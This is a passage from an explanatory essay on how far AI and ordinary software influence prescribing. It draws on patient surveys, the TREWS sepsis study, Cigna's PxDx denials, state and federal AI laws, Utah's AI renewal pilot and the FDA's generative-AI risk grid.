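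Patients may also know about AI in general without connecting it to medicine. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* surveyed patients at a public hospital in San Francisco. Most respondents (84%) were familiar with commercial uses of AI, but only 43% had heard of AI for diagnosis and 47% had heard of AI that summarises medical records. Only 5% of the people invited took part, and most of them were comfortable with technology, so awareness among all the hospital's patients could well be lower.

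### The missing question about prescriptions

None of these surveys asked people whether AI had helped choose one of their drugs or doses, and no other published survey seems to have asked this. In its closest question, Pew asked 1,737 people whether a provider should tell patients about AI that orders "prescription refills from a pharmacy", and 64% said yes.

Even the question about refills is ambiguous. Yam and colleagues group refills with scheduling as a behind-the-scenes administrative task, and many respondents probably imagined software that passes a request to the pharmacy. Utah's medical board regards a renewal as a clinical decision. Someone who doesn't mind AI sending the request might object to AI deciding whether they should stay on the drug.

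In *Should GenAI be allowed to provide care without human oversight?*, Pearl polled his readers about AI renewals. Nearly half supported Utah's pilot, some with reservations, and 11% opposed it entirely. Respondents chose to take part, so they don't represent the public. In his account of the results, Pearl also describes the AI as monitoring patients with chronic disease and renewing their drugs "all without human oversight". The pilot's chatbot interviews patients when they request a renewal but does not monitor them between requests, and physicians were still reviewing the renewals. If readers relied on a similar description, the poll measured support for a more autonomous system than the one in use.

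A better survey would ask patients about their most recent prescription and compare their answers with the EHR's logs. Researchers could then distinguish patients who did not notice a machine-learning tool from those who mistook an ordinary alert for AI.

### Comfort and trust

Surveys often ask whether people trust AI or are comfortable with it, but the answers can't be used to estimate how much AI people think they already receive. Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026) reports that 42% of adults were open to AI as part of their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024. AARP found that the share of older adults who believed their providers used AI rose over roughly the same period. People may become warier as they notice AI more, but these were different surveys of different groups.

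Older adults' comfort with AI depends on the task. In AARP's survey, 53% were comfortable with software that takes notes, 38% with AI that helps with a diagnosis or treatment recommendation, and 30% with AI that decides insurers' prior authorisations.

A person can also approve of AI without trusting it to make decisions. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 64% of respondents favoured using AI in healthcare, but 50% did not think they could trust a computer to make a medical decision. Most wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions that involved AI. These views are consistent, because people may want software to check a doctor's work but not to replace the doctor.

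Some questions about patients' trust in AI come close to the subject of prescribing. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* asked how much patients would trust AI to give "accurate information about your response to therapy". The therapy could be a drug, but the question is about a hypothetical system.

Survey methods can also change what respondents believe. For *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, researchers showed participants a video about how AI is used in medicine before asking whether it was important for them to know about its use in their care. The video gave participants a shared understanding, which helps when asking about preferences but would distort answers about what they had believed beforehand.

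### Clinicians who can't tell rules from learned models

Clinicians don't always know what kind of software they are using. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, at a community hospital in 2018 and 2019. They were well placed to compare rules with machine learning because TREWS had recently replaced a rule-based sepsis alert, which appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for inflammation and one for organ dysfunction.

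All of them preferred TREWS, yet most could not say how its logic differed from the old alert's. They often attributed the improvement simply to the larger number of measurements it considered. Some thought TREWS also checked whether each measurement had crossed a set threshold, when it had learned combinations of warning signs from past patients.

They still used the system, and learned to trust it by watching how it behaved and listening to colleagues who recommended it. One physician thought it would be enough to know that the system was a machine-learning tool that "does data mining". Knowing only that much may be enough for treating patients, but it makes doctors' answers to surveys about AI less reliable.

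The clinicians also played down the system's influence. They accepted that an alert could make them think of another diagnosis, but not that this swayed their decision. A doctor who thinks of sepsis an hour earlier, though, may order the antibiotic an hour earlier. The order then depends on the alert, even if the doctor feels that the decision was entirely their own.

The study is small and covers one hospital, where staff could attend training sessions and question the developers, so clinicians elsewhere may understand such tools even less. The interviews also took place before language models reached medicine. Doctors can now easily recognise AI when they type a question into a chatbot, but models that run in the background, such as Epic's sepsis model, are no easier to recognise than before.

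### Cigna's PxDx and the AI label

PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis"), a claim-review tool at the American health insurer Cigna, shows how ordinary software can come to be seen as AI. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna's method for reviewing claims needs no machine learning. Each claim has one code for the test or procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna had a list of the diagnoses for which it would pay for certain procedures, and the software checked each pair of codes against that list. If the pair was missing, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who could reject it along with many others without opening the patient's file. In one case ProPublica reported, Cigna refused to pay for a patient's vitamin D test.

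Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes and did not use AI. It also said the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anybody care. But commentators often discussed PxDx as an example of AI being used to deny claims, alongside nH Predict, a predictive model that the insurer UnitedHealth used to estimate how long patients would need nursing care. By Cigna's account, PxDx is much closer to a rule-based alert, such as the warning about warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, than to nH Predict.

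Cigna's system also resembles MedGuard, the Taiwanese system that looks for drugs without a matching diagnosis. An algorithm compiled MedGuard's table of drug-diagnosis pairs, while Cigna's list reflected the company's own coverage policies.

The serious complaint about PxDx was that doctors signed denials without reading the files, which would be just as bad if a neural network had selected the claims. Calling the tool AI misdescribes how it works and, more importantly, suggests that removing AI would solve the problem.

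Calling a prescribing system "AI" can also mislead. PYMNTS's *Utah Tests Allowing AI to OK Prescription Refills Without Physician Signoff* describes the state's AI as checking patients' data against rules that clinicians defined. If so, the most important part of a much-discussed AI prescriber may be hand-written logic. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) similarly describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a language model that handles the conversation with a fixed protocol behind it. That clearance seems to contradict Mesko's statement that the FDA had authorised no device with a language model by September 2026, unless Mesko meant only devices whose medical advice comes from the model.

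### Rules that apply only to AI

If lawmakers think that only AI software is dangerous, they may write rules that leave out other software. Software without AI can also cause serious harm. In *The Digital Doctor* (2015), the physician Robert Wachter describes a 2013 case at a San Francisco hospital, where a doctor ordered trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole for a 16-year-old boy. She wanted one 160 mg tablet and typed "160", but the order form's unit was milligrams per kilogram. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, so the software calculated a dose of 160 × 38.6 = 6,176 mg, or about 38½ tablets.

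A doctor and a pharmacist both overrode overdose alerts. A robot packed the tablets, and a nurse gave them to a boy, who had a seizure but survived. A law about AI would not have covered the order form or the alerts.

State laws on insurers' decisions differ in how well they avoid this gap. These laws can affect prescribing because an insurer's refusal may force a doctor to choose another drug. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" that an insurer uses to judge whether care is medically necessary, and requires a licensed clinician to make the decision. PxDx would count as a software tool whether or not it uses AI. Nebraska's LB 77, in force since January 2026, restricts denials that rest solely on an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm". A list that people wrote probably falls outside that phrase, though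 other parts of the law may still apply.

A bill in Congress could have the same weakness. According to Skeete's plain-language summary, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*, the bill would require a licensed professional to decide any denial that involves medical judgement. Cigna could argue that its doctors already did this when they signed the denials. The bill would also prohibit insurers from presuming that AI output is valid, and require the professional to evaluate the patient independently. These rules would prevent a doctor from rejecting hundreds of claims unread, but if the rules apply only to AI output, Cigna could reply that PxDx isn't AI.

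Since January 2026, a Texas disclosure law, HB 149, has required providers to tell patients when they use an AI system in their treatment. The law defines AI partly by whether a system infers how to produce its output, the same criterion that caused the dispute over regression in Europe. The woman on warfarin might therefore get a notice because a model estimated her risk of a resistant infection. She probably wouldn't get one if an order set had already ticked the antibiotic, although the ticked box might have influenced her treatment more.

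These laws therefore don't cover ordinary software, at least as written. There seems to be no documented case of a patient being harmed because a rule covered only AI, and malpractice law and professional licensing apply to doctors whatever software they use. It is also unclear whether exaggerated beliefs about AI led to the narrow wording. Lawmakers may have chosen it because AI was new, or because insurers would have opposed a wider law more strongly.

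### The FDA's two axes

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests a way to judge risk that hardly depends on the technology. The paper has no legal force, and the FDA page introducing it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it proposes no change of policy. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency issued a similar paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came only years later.

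The paper places each function of a device on a grid where risk rises along two axes, independence and consequence. The software's independence ranges from providing information, to directing somebody towards an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Consequence is how much harm could result if somebody relied on a wrong output.

The table's first two columns give four of the FDA's examples, as Innolitics describes them. The third column adds comparable tools that need no generative AI.

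| Function | Position on the grid | Comparable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a cardiovascular risk score | Provides information | PREVENT |
| Tells a patient how to adjust long-acting insulin | Directs action, serious consequences | A dosing app that follows a written protocol |
| Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat | Acts alone, milder consequences | A rule that sends routine renewals to the pharmacy |
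| Starts an order set for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke | Acts alone, severe consequences | An automated insulin pump |

The FDA had a good reason to write separately about generative AI. Digital Health Insights quotes the agency's view that methods for testing software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not work for generative AI devices. A tester can try every combination of inputs to a renewal rule with two conditions, but not every sentence a patient might type. Generative AI therefore needs different tests, but a wrong insulin dose does the same harm whichever kind of software recommended it.

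The FDA also looks at what software does rather than how it words its output. According to Hall Render's *FDA seeks input on the future of GenAI-enabled medical device oversight* (2026), an output can direct action even if it avoids words such as "recommend" or "should". Innolitics also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" does not make such an output less directive. By this reasoning, an order set with an antibiotic already ticked directs the doctor more than one with empty boxes, although neither makes a recommendation in words.

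A pre-ticked order set has little independence, because a doctor signs every order, but it could still influence far more prescriptions than an autonomous program with a thousand users. The grid is useful for judging the risk of a single device, but to find out which software affects the most patients, the FDA would also need to know how often clinicians use each tool and how often it changes an order.

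Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach". Innolitics explains that a device would first take standardised tests, which could cover drug interactions, contraindications and doses for patients with poor kidney function. Clinical checks would follow, and could include "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on real cases without affecting care. This can show whether the software's advice is right, but not whether doctors would follow it.

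### How doctors and industry responded

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that they came from patients, providers and device companies.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supported the two axes but wanted clearer criteria for placing a device on them. It warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the actual risk. The FDA's old policy on single recommendations had a similar effect, which lends the warning some support.

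The Chamber also asked the FDA not to classify software as a device solely because it uses generative AI. Companies would benefit, since this could keep some of their products outside the FDA's authority. The principle is still sensible, and it should also mean that software isn't exempt merely because its rules are hand-written.

Doctors and other providers were more concerned with responsibility. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups wanted technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, because the companies are best able to evaluate them. The American Medical Association has called for oversight based on risk.

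The providers' argument is strong for a language model that a doctor can't inspect, but weaker for software that hospitals configure themselves. In the Leapfrog test, Medi-Span's rules caught far fewer dangerous orders in hospitals than they did at factory settings. Holding only the developer responsible would miss many of the decisions behind that gap. Hospitals also set thresholds for machine-learning models and decide who receives the alerts, so they should probably share responsibility for those models.

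### "AI already prescribes"

People who believe that AI already prescribes may treat the question of whether it should as settled. Fortune's report shows that such claims exist. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* quotes Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, who describes Utah as "giving something that is not human a medical license". Bressman was talking about the pilot's practical effect, but his description was premature while physicians still approved each renewal. Legally, the state had only promised not to enforce certain rules.

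It is harder to find anyone who used the claim that AI already prescribes to justify further delegation. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy instead cited "Kevin's Law" provisions on pharmacists' emergency refills as evidence that renewals with limited information were already normal.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 doesn't fit this explanation well either. Representative David Schweikert, a Republican from Arizona, introduced the bill in January 2025, a year before Utah announced its pilot. Federal law lets pharmacies dispense prescription drugs only on the order of a practitioner licensed by law to administer them. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would count AI and machine-learning technology as such a practitioner if a state statute authorised the technology to prescribe the drug and the FDA approved, cleared or otherwise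 authorised the technology.

The bill therefore assumes that AI does not yet count as a prescriber under federal law. Utah's arrangement might not meet the bill's first condition, because the state waived its rules through an agreement with one company rather than passing a statute that authorises software to prescribe particular drugs.

*Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA-approved drugs*, an article on Rep. David Schweikert's website, calls the bill's text "vanishingly short" and notes that it doesn't specify any drugs or clinical settings. The operative text doesn't define AI either. A hand-written rule that renewed prescriptions automatically might not count as AI under the bill, even though it would delegate the same decision.

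Reports about the bill have also been misleading. Another article on his website is titled *Congressman introduces bill that would allow AI to replace your doctor* (2025), but the bill would only remove a federal obstacle and would leave each state free to refuse. The article says Schweikert had tried to pass identical legislation in 2021 and 2023, so interest in AI prescribing began well before anyone could plausibly say that AI already prescribed.

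Publicity about Utah's pilot hasn't led Congress to treat delegating prescribing to AI as settled. PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. The pilot may even have strengthened the opposition. The Associated Press (2026) reported that it had alarmed doctors, lawyers and public health experts, and Utah's medical board demanded its suspension. The phrase "AI already prescribes" might still influence lawmakers elsewhere, but so far there is evidence only that people use such language.

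### Attention to alerts and defaults

Alarm about autonomous AI could also distract people from alerts and defaults, which affect many more prescriptions today. Recent state rules concentrate on newer tools. Horowitz (2026) reports in *States are writing their own playbook* that states are setting different limits on AI in chatbots, recordings of visits and mental health care. ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, ranked AI first on its list of technology hazards for 2025 and misuse of AI chatbots first for 2026.

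This shows that AI gets a lot of attention, but not that it takes attention away from alerts. Doctors were overriding most alerts long before anyone worried about AI prescribing. The share of hospitals that met Leapfrog's order-entry standard rose between 2018 and 2025, while interest in AI was growing rapidly. The standard is lenient, but the improvement suggests that there was no general loss of interest in ordinary software.

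AI is more likely to draw attention away from rule-based alerts inside a hospital, where the staff who maintain drug interaction rules may also have to assess new AI products and can easily overlook broken reminders. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly hospitals repair faulty rules before and after they start a large AI project. Without such a study, the claim that AI crowds out work on alerts is plausible but untested.

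### Why underestimating AI may cost more

Most people seem to underestimate how much AI is used, which is the strongest objection to the concern about exaggeration. In Pew's survey, for every person who said that a provider had used AI in their care, more than two said no and almost three were unsure. Patients who don't know that software drafted their notes have less reason to check whether the draft lists all their drugs. 72% of respondents told Pew that it was very or extremely important for a provider to tell them about AI use.

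Official figures also leave out patients' own use of chatbots. Pew found that 51% of adults use chatbots, and 44% of those users get information about treatments from them. That is about 22% of all adults, more than the 16% who think a provider has used AI in their care. AARP found that 23% of people aged 50 and over had used generative AI for their own health in the past year, and 62% of those users had looked up a medication with it, or about 14% of the age group.

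These conversations can change what patients take without changing any prescription. Suppose the woman on warfarin asks a chatbot about her new antibiotic, reads that the two drugs interact and decides not to take the antibiotic. Her EHR still shows the order, and an alert log might record that the doctor overrode a warning, but neither shows that a language model led her to leave the infection untreated. Another patient might ask for a drug by name because a chatbot suggested it, and the doctor might never find out.

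Some patients use AI instead of seeing a doctor. HealthDay's *One in four use AI for health information* (2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days, 27% said they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% said they could not pay for one. Studies of prescriptions will miss any of these people who never ask for a prescription.

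The size of this group is easy to exaggerate, though. Ohio State reported that 51% of the adults it surveyed had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. But a KFF poll that PBS cites found that only about three in ten adults had sought health information from AI in the past year, so the 51% is probably a share of people who already use AI rather than of all adults.

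Rapid growth makes underestimation more dangerous. If machine learning changed 0.5% of prescriptions today and the share doubled every year (both figures are invented), it would reach 4% in three years and 16% in five. The FDA's earlier work on AI took years to get from a discussion paper to guidance, so regulators who waited until AI clearly influenced a large share of prescriptions would start too late. Utah has continued to expand its programme. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, reports that three pilots approved in October could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review.

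This is a good argument for preparing now, and a better one than the claim that AI already runs much of prescribing. The evidence that the public underestimates AI is also stronger than the evidence that exaggeration has distorted any rule, but that doesn't mean underestimating AI has done more harm. Most uses patients overlook involve notes, messages and images, and nobody has measured how many wrong prescriptions result from them. The harm from ordinary software is better documented, partly because researchers have had decades to study it.

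Correcting a patient's belief that her care involves no AI can lead her to think that AI chose her drugs. A patient who reads "we use AI in your care" might conclude that the software chose her antibiotic when it only wrote up the visit. The wording "Software drafted your visit note, and your doctor chose the drug" would avoid both mistakes, provided that somebody had checked that it was true.
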